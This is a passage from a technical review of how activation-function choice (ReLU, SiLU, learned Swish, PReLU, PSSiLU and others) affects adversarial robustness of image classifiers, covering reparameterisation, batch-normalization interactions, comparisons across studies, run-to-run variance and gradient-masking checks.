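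RCR-AF is weaker evidence about curvature because β also changes the clipping. At β = 5 the clipping limit is about 13, which pre-activations rarely reach. At β = 36 it is 1.85, low enough to cap the outputs of many units, much like the capped ReLU of Zantedeschi and colleagues. The gain could therefore have come from the change in curvature or the change in clipping. The comparison with ReLU is also uneven, because the RCR-AF figures come from one run at each of many sharpness values, while the others are the best of three runs.

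Yu, Wang and colleagues explain the gain through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Their bound on this complexity falls steadily as β rises, which would favour the highest β. But robust accuracy peaked at β = 36 in tests that went up to 50, so the bound cannot explain which setting is best.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and instead found ReLU the best for robust and clean accuracy together. The others included GELU, SiLU, Softplus and Mish, which at their usual settings all have a curvature below 1. Yu, Su and Zhu also found little or no advantage over ReLU in that range. The result is therefore little evidence about sharper versions of Swish or Softplus.

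### Why weights can replace sharpness

Curvature is not a fixed property of what a Swish network computes. Since SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), putting z = βx gives

x · σ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β

A Swish unit with any sharpness is therefore a SiLU unit with rescaled weights. For example, a Swish unit with β = 10, an incoming weight of 0.2, a constant of −0.1 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes the same function as a SiLU unit with an incoming weight of 2, a constant of −1 and an outgoing weight of 0.3. For an input of 1, the Swish unit has a pre-activation of 0.1 and passes on 3 × 0.1 × σ(1) = 0.219. The SiLU unit has a pre-activation of 1 and passes on 0.3 × 1 × σ(1) = 0.219.

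The input Hessian is also identical, because moving from Swish to SiLU divides both the activation's curvature and the outgoing weight by 10 but multiplies the square of the incoming weights by 100. An explanation based only on the activation's curvature therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of where to put the factor β.

Softplus can be rescaled in the same way, but Leaky ReLU cannot, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number and leaves k unchanged. Changing k therefore changes what a single unit can compute, whereas changing β only changes which weights the unit needs.

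Even so, β can matter a great deal in practice, because networks that compute the same function with different weights can train differently. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of a Swish unit with β = 10 both have length 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, which is 2. The equivalent SiLU unit has incoming weights of length 10 and outgoing weights of length 0.1, for a penalty of 100.01. Weight decay therefore pushes a SiLU network strongly towards gentle bends, but penalises sharp bends very little in a network with β = 10. If the two networks start from the same random weights, they also start as different functions, and the same learning rate changes them at different speeds.

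Batch normalization, which standard ResNets use throughout, changes this picture. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, gives the resulting pre-activation as

x = γ · (z − mean of z)/(standard deviation of z) + b

where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs, and the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of training images. The scale γ and the shift b are learned. Doubling all the incoming weights doubles z, its mean and its standard deviation, so x stays the same. These weights can no longer absorb β, but γ and b can, because multiplying both by 10 turns a SiLU unit into the equivalent of Swish with β = 10, apart from the size of its output. If another normalization follows, it removes this remaining factor too. (In a ResNet, skip connections add the outputs of different layers together, so the network cannot always rescale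 one layer on its own.)

Van Laarhoven shows that weight decay on the incoming weights only changes the effective learning rate, which rises as the weights shrink, and does not make the computed function any simpler. The effect of weight decay on γ depends on the activation. With ReLU, shrinking γ and b together only shrinks the output, which the next normalization reverses. With Swish, it also lowers the effective sharpness βγ and makes the unit more linear. A training recipe that applies weight decay to γ could therefore favour a higher β than one that doesn't.

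The best range of curvature, 4 to 10, makes most sense relative to the spread of the pre-activations. Swish bends between about −1.28/β and 1.28/β, where its slope climbs from 0 to 1. If pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 80% of them fall within this bend for SiLU, but only 5% to 13% do for Swish with a curvature between 4 and 10. With a typical γ of 2, which doubles the spread, the same share would fall within the bend at half the curvature. Neither Singla and colleagues nor Yu, Su and Zhu report the γ values their networks learned, so the effective sharpness after training is unknown.

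Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) accounted for this interaction when they trained low-curvature networks in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They let each layer learn the β of a shifted Softplus, and penalised both high values of β and the amount by which each batch normalization layer could amplify its input. When they forced that amplification down to 1, networks tended to diverge or fail to train. They measured curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient, because multiplying a network's output by a constant changes the size of the Hessian but doesn't make the network any more or less linear.

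The weight Hessian that Yu, Su and Zhu use to explain their peak has a similar problem. Van Laarhoven shows that, with batch normalization, doubling a unit's incoming weights divides the second derivatives with respect to those weights by four without changing the network's predictions. Part of the variation Yu, Su and Zhu measured could therefore come from the activations' effect on weight size. Showing that the best activations lead to flatter minima would require a comparison that corrects for the size of the weights.

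## Letting the network learn the activation's shape

Yu, Su and Zhu found their best sharpness by training a separate network for each of 50 values. Yu, Wang and colleagues put one adversarial training run for RCR-AF at about 28 hours on a single graphics card, so 50 runs would take about 1,400 hours. A network can instead learn the parameter along with its weights by gradient descent, in a single run. PReLU learns the negative slope k this way because, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), k is hard to choose for Leaky ReLU. But gradient descent adjusts the parameter to lower the loss on the training examples, and the resulting value may not give the highest robust accuracy on new images.

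### The gradient for PReLU's slope

Only units with a negative pre-activation x train the slope, and for them the derivative of the output with respect to k is x. By the chain rule, with g again the derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's output,

∂L/∂k = sum of g · x over all units that use k and have x < 0

Suppose two units share k = 0.25. The first has x = −2 and g = −1, so the loss would fall if its output rose, and it contributes +2 to the derivative of the loss with respect to k. The second has x = −3 and g = 0.5, and it contributes −1.5. The sum is +0.5, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers k to 0.20. The first unit's output rises from −0.5 to −0.4, which lowers the loss. The second's rises from −0.75 to −0.60, which raises the loss by a smaller amount.

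The number of units that share a slope therefore matters. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) describes using one slope per unit or per filter, and each filter in a convolutional layer produces one channel. A standard ResNet-18 has 17 activation layers with 3,904 channels in total, so it would learn 3,904 slopes if each channel had its own, or 17 if each layer did. If the whole network shared one slope, that slope would have to suit every layer, but the slopes that He and colleagues' network learned on ImageNet differed widely between layers.

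In adversarial training, k is one of the weights θ in the outer problem. The attack holds k fixed while it searches for a perturbation, and both x and g in the formula then come from the perturbed image. Training therefore fits the slope to adversarial examples made with the current slope. The derivative treats the perturbed image as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of k on the attack's strength. A slope that happens to weaken the attack would still produce a low training loss, which is one reason to test the finished network with AutoAttack.

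### PReLU falls behind ReLU

Dai and colleagues trained networks against PGD-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget. All units in a network shared the activation's parameters. PReLU started at k = 0, where it equals ReLU, and Swish and Softplus started at β = 1. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, while others also trained on six million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 and for WRN-28-10, a much larger Wide ResNet with 28 layers.

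| Activation | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | ResNet-18, with synthetic images | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | WRN-28-10, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| PReLU | 43.53% | 53.66% | 43.62% | 58.74% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| Swish, learned β | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 44.64% | 49.41% | 44.41% | 49.14% |
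| Softplus, learned β | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

With only CIFAR-10 as training data, PReLU trailed ReLU by 1.1 points on ResNet-18 and by 2.4 points on WRN-28-10. With the synthetic images added, PReLU matched ReLU on ResNet-18 and trailed it by half a point on WRN-28-10.

The appendix adds ten more comparisons, covering another architecture, other datasets, TRADES training, and a perturbation budget of 0.5 in Euclidean length. Across all 14 comparisons, PReLU was less robust than ReLU in 12, equal in one, and 0.3 points better in one. Its worst result against ReLU was under the Euclidean budget, where it reached 57.5% and ReLU reached 65.1%. Each figure comes from a single network, but chance is unlikely to explain why PReLU did worse in 12 of the 14.

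However, sharing one slope across the network puts PReLU at a disadvantage, because it can no longer fit the slope to each layer, which had made it useful in ordinary training. These results are therefore evidence against a single learned slope, but weaker evidence about PReLU with a slope per layer or per channel.

### What shapes training finds

Dai and colleagues plotted the learned activations of 11 networks. PReLU's slope had turned negative, so that negative pre-activations gave positive outputs, whereas ordinary training on ImageNet had produced positive slopes. Swish and Softplus had both sharpened towards ReLU. (The plots come without a list of the final values of k and β.)

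Dai and colleagues had found that these shapes also made normally trained networks harder to attack with limited effort. They conclude that the same properties help a network fit its training data, which seems right, but for PReLU the better fit did not carry over to test images. The same happened with the fixed slopes that Singla and colleagues tried. Going from k = 0 to k = −0.2 raised robust accuracy on training images but lowered it on test images. Gradient descent uses only the training images, so it would push k below zero.

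In the experiments of Singla and colleagues, making the activation sharper by raising β improved both numbers. Learned Swish was more robust than ReLU in all 14 comparisons by Dai and colleagues, by 1.3 points on average. It was more robust than SiLU, the function it starts from, in six of the seven comparisons with additional synthetic training images but in only three of the seven without. Dai and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting, because learned activations reached higher PGD-10 accuracy on training images than fixed ones, but without the synthetic images this did not lead to higher test accuracy.

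One extra parameter adds little capacity to overfit, so β more likely matters because it changes how well the millions of other parameters can fit the training set. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the network being able to represent more functions. This makes sense for k, which changes what a single unit can compute, but is less convincing for β, because the scale and shift in batch normalization can already sharpen a SiLU unit, at least where skip connections don't interfere. Yet on WRN-28-10 with synthetic images, letting Softplus learn β raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 60.9%. If both networks could represent roughly the same functions, this gain of nearly 12 points came from how easily training reached the better ones. Changing a shared β sharpens every unit in one step, while the batch normalization scales have to grow channel by channel.

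### PSSiLU

Dai and colleagues designed a new activation, the parametric shifted SiLU or PSSiLU, to combine adjustable sharpness with positive outputs for negative inputs:

f(x) = x · (σ(βx) − s)/(1 − s)

Here β is the sharpness and s, between 0 and 1, is the shift. (Dai and colleagues write α for the sharpness and β for the shift.) At s = 0 the function is Swish. Splitting the fraction shows what the shift does:

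f(x) = Swish(x)/(1 − s) − x · s/(1 − s)

PSSiLU is an enlarged Swish minus a straight line. Its slope still approaches 1 for large positive inputs, but it approaches −s/(1 − s) for large negative inputs, much like a PReLU with negative k. With β = 1 and s = 0.3, an input of −3 gives an output of 1.08, compared with −0.14 for SiLU. The second derivative is that of Swish divided by 1 − s, so s = 0.3 makes the curvature 1.43 times as high.

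The left-hand slope is very sensitive to s, going from −0.43 at s = 0.3 to −1 at s = 0.5 and −4 at s = 0.8. To keep s small, Dai and colleagues added 10 · |s| to the training loss and clipped the derivative for s to a magnitude of at most 0.01. When they varied the penalty's coefficient on a ResNet-18, even 0.1 gave much higher robust accuracy than no penalty, and 10 gave the highest.

With the synthetic images, PSSiLU reached 61.96% robust accuracy on WRN-28-10, 2.7 points above ReLU and then the best in its category on RobustBench. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.92% to 87.02%. On ResNet-18, PSSiLU gained 4.5 points with two additional parameters. This brought ResNet-18 within 1.1 points of the ReLU version of WRN-28-10, which has 25.3 million more parameters.

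### A shift that ends at zero

By the end of training, s was zero, so the PSSiLU networks had become Swish networks with a learned β. Dai and colleagues had also trained learned Swish directly, but with the synthetic images, PSSiLU scored 3.0 points higher on ResNet-18 and 1.6 points higher on WRN-28-10. They found this surprising and suggest that varying s during training can help the optimizer reach a better minimum than it would with learned Swish.

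The training settings make such a route unlikely. PSSiLU started from SiLU's shape, so s was zero at both the beginning and the end. The penalty contributes a derivative of size 10 that always pushes s back towards zero, so any step away from zero is followed by a step back unless the classification loss pushes the other way with a derivative above 10. With the derivative clipped to 0.01 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, each plain gradient step moves s by at most 0.001. If the classification loss's derivative stayed below 10, s stayed near zero and PSSiLU was practically learned Swish throughout training. That derivative may have exceeded 10, because every unit in the network contributes to it. A plot of s during training would settle the question, but the paper shows only the final shapes.

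Chance is the obvious alternative explanation. Dai and colleagues ran adversarial training once for each network, using the same random seed throughout. The appendix mentions three trials per setting, but only for the normally trained networks. A common seed gives two networks the same starting weights, but a slight difference in their activations can still lead training to different final weights.

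Published estimates of this variation differ a good deal:

- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 ranged from 52.28% to 52.80%, a standard deviation of 0.18 points.
- *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used five seeds and included AutoAttack among its tests, and describes the results as fairly robust to network initialization.
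- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained WRN-28-10 against single-step attacks with three seeds. Where training had not collapsed, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was between about 0.4 and 0.9 points.

AutoAttack's own randomness hardly matters. When Croce and colleagues repeated it on one finished WRN-28-10, the standard deviation was 0.016 points.

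The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run. If a single run's standard deviation is 0.18 points, the 3.0-point gap is about twelve standard deviations of the difference, and chance could not explain it. If it is 0.9 points, the same gap is 2.4 standard deviations, and the 1.6-point gap on WRN-28-10 is only 1.3, which is unremarkable. None of these studies used six million synthetic images, so it isn't clear which standard deviation applies.

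The other comparisons in the same paper are more informative. Across all 14, PSSiLU beat learned Swish in four, tied in one and lost in nine, and the average difference was almost zero. When Dai and colleagues replaced the synthetic images with 500,000 additional photographs, PSSiLU fell 2.3 points behind learned Swish on the same WRN-28-10. An optimization benefit that reverses when the extra data changes is of little use. The 14 differences have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the two activations were the same function, run-to-run variation with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points would produce that spread. That much variation is high, but within the range of published estimates.

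So the gain from the second parameter is probably mostly noise, and the gain over ReLU is better evidence for a learned sharpness than for the shift. However, a ResNet-18 with s fixed at 0.3 reached 56.8% with the synthetic images, 1.6 points above learned Swish, so a real shift might help when there is plenty of data. This was again a single run, and with CIFAR-10 alone the same activation reached only 42.7%, below ReLU.

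### Later tests

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) tested the same activations on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and single-step adversarial training. The comparison used PGD-10 at 4/255, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 30.38% |
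| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |
| Swish, learned β | 56.38% | 33.76% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% |

PReLU was again no better than ReLU, and PSSiLU was 1.5 points less robust than learned Swish. Repeated runs of the ReLU network had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the gap between SiLU and learned Swish may be noise, but PSSiLU's lower robustness probably isn't. Peng and colleagues recommend plain SiLU. Learning β brought no gain at this budget even though ImageNet has far more training images than CIFAR-10, which casts some doubt on the idea that learned activations only need more data.

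The more recent activations from Yu, Su and Zhu and from Yu, Wang and colleagues also have adjustable parameters, but both groups set them by hand. Yu, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could use reinforcement learning to search for good values. Yu, Su and Zhu report 54.79% under AutoAttack for Swish with β = 14, which is 9.3 points higher than the 45.45% that Dai and colleagues report for a learned β on the same architecture without additional images. Most of that gap may come from the training method, because the ReLU networks in the two studies also differ by 6.8 points. The remaining 2.5 points or so could mean that gradient descent finds a worse β than a sweep does, or that the best of the sweep's 50 runs was partly lucky. Training a network with a learned β under the same recipe as the sweep would separate these two explanations.

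## Why comparisons of activations disagree

Yu, Su and Zhu trained ReLU ResNet-18s on the same CIFAR-10 images as Dai and colleagues, but the two groups' results under AutoAttack differ by 6.8 points. The difference must come mostly from the training recipe (the loss, training attack, learning rate, weight decay, data augmentation and number of passes through the data). Activations often differ by only a point or two, so a recipe that slightly favors one can reverse their order.

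### The size of recipe effects

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured many of these effects separately. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with ReLU, trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss on PGD-10 examples at 8/255. They tested with a combination of APGD on two losses and MultiTargeted, an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On two published networks, this combination came within 0.06 points of AutoAttack.

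| Change to the baseline | Effect on robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| No weight decay, instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴ | −5.06 |
| Learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, instead of in two steps | −3.31 |
| Two attack steps in training, instead of ten | −3.05 |
| 400 passes through the data, instead of 200 | −0.64 |
| SiLU, instead of ReLU | +0.60 |
| TRADES loss | +1.11 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 |
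| Much larger network (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for testing. Nearly every other change in the table had a larger effect than the activation.

Gowal and colleagues also compared six activations, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional photographs that a separate classifier had labelled.

| Activation | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, with extra photographs |
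|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU came first both with and without the extra photographs. The paper's text reports a gain over ReLU of 1.13 points with them and 0.8 without, but the detailed results list the gain without them as 0.60. GELU moved from fourth place to second when the photographs were added. Smoothness did not predict the order. Softplus and ELU are smooth but trailed ReLU in both settings, while Leaky ReLU, which has a kink, finished slightly ahead of ReLU.

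Ten ReLU runs varied by ±0.23 points without extra data and ±0.25 with it, so the order of Leaky ReLU, ReLU, GELU and Softplus on CIFAR-10 alone could easily be due to chance. SiLU's lead is less likely to be, at about 2.5 times the variation without extra data and more than four times with it. For each activation other than ReLU, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation images, which gives these activations a small advantage over the ReLU average. They conclude that ReLU "remains a good choice".

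The results of Gowal and colleagues may also explain why Xie and colleagues, who trained against a single-step attack, found a much larger gain on ImageNet. When Gowal and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two attack steps instead of one, robust accuracy rose from 33.48% to 47.75%, and ten steps gave 50.80%. If a smooth activation mainly compensates for a weak training attack, it would add little when the network is trained against PGD-10. However, Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps only for ReLU, so their results don't test this. On ImageNet, a second step had improved ReLU's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

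### One weight decay for every activation

Most comparisons give every activation the same weight decay, which may put some of them at a disadvantage. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues compared activations on CIFAR-10 and had to lower the weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for some of them, because those networks performed much worse at the higher value. Yet in another experiment, where they compared weight decays of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, the highest gave the best robustness. Using 5 × 10⁻⁴ for every activation would therefore have made some look much worse than they do with a suitable weight decay.

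*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tuned the weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU, choosing from the same three values. The best value differed between activations but was generally one of the higher ones. For the three smooth functions, it was also crucial to exclude the scale γ and shift b of batch normalization from weight decay.

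Huang and colleagues do not explain this, but weight decay pulls γ towards zero. A smaller γ makes a smooth unit more linear but does not change ReLU's shape.

The following table shows how quickly this happens when b is 0, so that the pre-activations have mean 0 and standard deviation γ. It gives the activation's slope one standard deviation above the mean (x = γ) minus its slope one standard deviation below (x = −γ). This difference would be 0 for a straight line.

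| Activation | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1.17 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| SiLU | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At γ = 0.1, a SiLU layer is close to linear, and so is a Softplus layer with β = 1.

Weight decay shrinks γ fast enough to matter. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, both common settings, each training step shrinks γ by a fraction roughly equal to the weight decay. A batch size of 128 gives 391 steps per pass through CIFAR-10, so if the loss had no effect on γ, it would halve every 3.5 passes at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and every 35 passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In practice, the loss gradient opposes this shrinkage because the loss would rise if the layers became nearly linear, and γ settles where the two effects balance.

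The pull on γ would also explain why Pang and colleagues had to lower the weight decay for some activations, provided it applied to γ and b, as it does by default in common software. But this effect can't be equally important everywhere, because SiLU still came first in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, who describe their weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ as global, which suggests that it included γ and b. A direct test would record γ during training, with and without weight decay on γ and b.

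### A longer recipe that reverses the order

With the weight decay tuned and γ and b exempt, Huang and colleagues compared the four activations in networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They repeated the experiments with different random seeds. Under their baseline recipe, the smooth activations did not improve on ReLU in most combinations of dataset and size. They then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a longer recipe, and the smooth activations pulled ahead, SiLU in particular. (They show these results as charts, without exact figures.)

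| | Baseline recipe | Longer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 100 | 400 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cuts | after 75 and 90 passes | once, two thirds of the way through |
| Weight averaging | no | yes |
| Loss | TRADES | TRADES |
| Step size of the training attack | 2/255 throughout | 0.1 for five steps, then 0.01 |

The loss is the same in both columns, so it can't be responsible for the reversal. Almost everything else changed at once.

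Differences in the number of passes over the training data are a plausible explanation for the disagreement. In the experiments of Singla and colleagues, SiLU fitted the training images more slowly than ReLU and lost less robust accuracy late in training. A short training run may stop before SiLU has caught up, while a long one gives ReLU more time to overfit. Weight averaging complicates this explanation because it also reduces the harm from training too long. Gowal and colleagues found that an averaged ReLU network kept its best robust accuracy for about 25 passes. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train both activations for 400 passes without averaging and for 100 passes with it.

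Network size alone does not explain why the studies disagree. Huang and colleagues point out that most earlier evidence for smooth activations on CIFAR-10 came from relatively small networks, including the ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues used. Singla and colleagues found that ReLU caught up with SiLU in very wide networks. But in Huang and colleagues' baseline results, ReLU did better at most network sizes, so a small network is not enough for a smooth activation to outperform it.

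Huang and colleagues chose ReLU for their network design, RobustResNet. Its smallest version reached 63.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using the longer recipe and 500,000 extra images. A SiLU version might have scored higher, since SiLU did better than ReLU under that recipe in their comparison.

### Choosing by FGSM accuracy

The largest recent comparison by number of activations favours ReLU, but it ranked them by robust accuracy under a weak attack, FGSM at 8/255. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 66 combinations of eleven activations, three strengths of PGD and two learning rate schedules.

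Even a test with PGD-40, a much stronger attack than FGSM, can rank two training methods in the wrong order. Gowal and colleagues tried switching to the margin loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one, to generate training examples. Under PGD-40 on the margin loss, this change appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.87% to 54.72%. Under their stronger combination of attacks, it lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.79%. FGSM results are therefore weak evidence for the order of eleven activations.

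Dang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images, because noise can disrupt a carefully computed perturbation. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the perturbation budget. Randomising the input is a known cause of gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many random draws, but plain FGSM doesn't do this. The reported clean accuracy of 99.26% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training is also puzzling, since the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench reaches 94.78%.

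The support for ReLU is limited, because most of the other activations beat it on either clean or robust accuracy, though none beat it on both. Dang and colleagues' recommendations also depend on the training setup. They recommend ReLU for a fixed learning rate and CELU when the training attack is strong, and they call TeLU (x · tanh(eˣ), proposed by Fernandez and Mali) a strong alternative when the learning rate falls during training. Changing from a fixed to a falling learning rate lowered a ReLU network's FGSM accuracy from 65.41% to 55.95%.

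The study shows which activations work well with this defence against a one-step attack. It also adds to the evidence that the ranking of activations changes with the training recipe. It doesn't show that ReLU would rank first under AutoAttack.

### SiLU with additional training images

The sharpest disagreement is about SiLU in a WRN-28-10 trained with extra images. Gowal and colleagues found it 1.13 points better than ReLU, while Dai and colleagues found it 4.2 points worse.

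| | Gowal and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images | 500,000 photographs | 6 million synthetic images |
| ReLU, CIFAR-10 only | 50.80% | 45.98% |
| SiLU, CIFAR-10 only | 51.40% | 47.51% |
| ReLU, with extra images | 58.41% | 59.27% |
| SiLU, with extra images | 59.54% | 55.10% |

Without extra synthetic images, the two studies agree that SiLU is slightly better than ReLU. Adding the images improved SiLU by similar amounts, 8.1 points in one study and 7.6 in the other. ReLU's gain differed much more, at 7.6 points for Gowal and colleagues and 13.3 for Dai and colleagues. An explanation of the disagreement therefore has to cover why ReLU gained so much from the synthetic images as well as why SiLU did not.

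The test attack does not explain the disagreement, because the combination of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used gives results close to AutoAttack's. The loss is also an unlikely cause, since both groups trained these networks with ordinary adversarial training against PGD-10.

Chance could explain part of the 4.2-point gap, since Dai and colleagues trained each network only once, but only an unusually bad run could explain all of it. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the highest of the earlier estimates, the gap is about 3.3 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. With the ±0.25 points that Gowal and colleagues measured, it would be about 12 standard deviations.

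The amount of data is a more promising explanation. With six million extra images, overfitting matters less, and how well the network can fit the data matters more. Activations that curve gently could then do worse. Softplus with β = 1 curves even more gently than SiLU, and it trailed ReLU by 10.1 points in the same experiment. When the network could learn β, both Swish and Softplus beat ReLU. But something else about the larger network must also be involved, because SiLU beat ReLU by 0.4 points on the much smaller ResNet-18, which should have more difficulty fitting six million images.

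One possible explanation is that weight decay on γ makes SiLU layers too linear. A learned β could counteract this by growing as γ shrinks. A single β shared by the whole network also adds very little to the weight decay penalty, whereas every channel has its own γ. This would fit the recovery with learned β, but it is untested.

The training schedule is another untested explanation. Gowal and colleagues trained for 19,500 steps, each with 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 extra photographs, so they used each photograph about 20 times. With six million images, the same schedule would use each one fewer than twice. Training length can change robust accuracy enough to explain the disagreement. For their ReLU network with extra photographs, robust accuracy was 53.20% after the equivalent of 100 passes through CIFAR-10, 58.41% after 400 and 56.98% after 800. If SiLU and ReLU reach their best accuracy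 at different training lengths, using one schedule for both could lower either one's result by several points.

The kind of image could also matter, since generated images differ from photographs. Comparing the published gain of 1.13 points with the loss of 4.2 can't separate its effect from those of the amount of data and the schedule, because all three may differ between the two recipes. The clearest test would take one recipe and change only the extra images, then only the schedule, with several runs of each activation.

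### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would tune the training recipe separately for each activation, including ReLU, with the same number of trials. The learning rate, weight decay and length of training matter most. γ and b should be exempt from weight decay, or the comparison should be run with and without the exemption. Results are biased towards ReLU if every activation uses settings that earlier work developed for ReLU, and towards the new activation if only that one is tuned.

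Comparing activations without tuning the training settings can be uninformative, as results in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) show. Lechner and colleagues trained small networks to steer a robot from laser scans, using certified training, a method that guarantees the robot never drives into an obstacle. At a middle safety level, replacing the baseline's activation with ELU lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 53.6%. But ELU also lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 73.3% under ordinary training with the same learning rate, so certified training did not cause all of the loss. Lechner and colleagues suggest that certified training may need different settings.

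The number of runs should depend on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation is 0.25 points per run, three runs of each activation are enough to detect SiLU's gain of 0.6, because the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the same precision would take about 40 runs of each, which is more than most groups could run. A study with fewer runs can still be useful if it reports the variation and doesn't rank activations whose differences fall within it.

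Each network also needs its own stopping point, chosen on a validation set separate from the training and test sets. Reporting the final checkpoint too would show how much the results depend on early stopping. Tuning should use the same validation set, with an attack strong enough that networks can't score well through gradient masking. The chosen networks should then be tested with AutoAttack on the test set.

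Huang and colleagues found opposite rankings under two reasonable training recipes, so a comparison should include at least a short recipe and a long one with weight averaging, and should test each with more than one network size and different amounts of data. An activation that performs best under only one recipe may still be the right choice for that recipe, but that result does not justify recommending it generally.

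## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

A well-tuned comparison can still mislead if the test attack works better on one activation than on another. Suppose that permitted changes could fool a ReLU network and a SiLU network on the same 65% of images. If PGD fools the ReLU network on all 65% but the SiLU network on only 58%, SiLU appears seven points more robust even though the two networks are equally robust. Such a false gain should shrink under stronger attacks. On ImageNet, where studies report the largest gains, GELU's lead over ReLU grew as the attack got stronger.

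### Signs of a failed attack

The simplest check is to give PGD more steps and more random starting points. Robust accuracy should fall at first and then level off, once PGD has found nearly all the adversarial examples it can find. But accuracy can also level off because the attack is failing. If the gradient is zero around an image, PGD stays at its starting point no matter how many steps it takes.

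Attacking with a larger budget exposes some of these cases. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. All images then look identical, so no network can correctly classify more than 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set or 0.1% of ImageNet's. If a network scores much higher, the attack has missed a change that requires no gradient, and the score is not evidence of robustness.

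Query-based attacks such as Square Attack don't use gradients, so uninformative gradients can't hinder them. They are usually weaker than gradient attacks, so if one succeeds on images where PGD did not, PGD was probably an unreliable test. Transfer attacks provide a similar check. The attacker makes adversarial examples on one network, say one with ReLU, and tries them on another with SiLU. These examples normally cause fewer errors than examples made for the SiLU network, so gradient masking is likely if they cause more.

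Software can automate part of this work. *Auto-ART* (2026) checked whether an attack had converged and flagged 11 of 12 configurations with known gradient masking. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how often this check would miss a new kind of masking. AutoAttack also warns of some possible overestimates of robustness. Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit attacks designed for the particular defence, especially where this warning appears.

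A defence that uses an unusual activation can do badly under stronger attacks. An older copy of RobustBench includes a defence based on k-winners-take-all, an activation that keeps only the largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The defence had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at a nearly identical budget of 8/255. The two networks have different architectures, so the activation may not account for the whole difference.

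### Substituting a smooth slope

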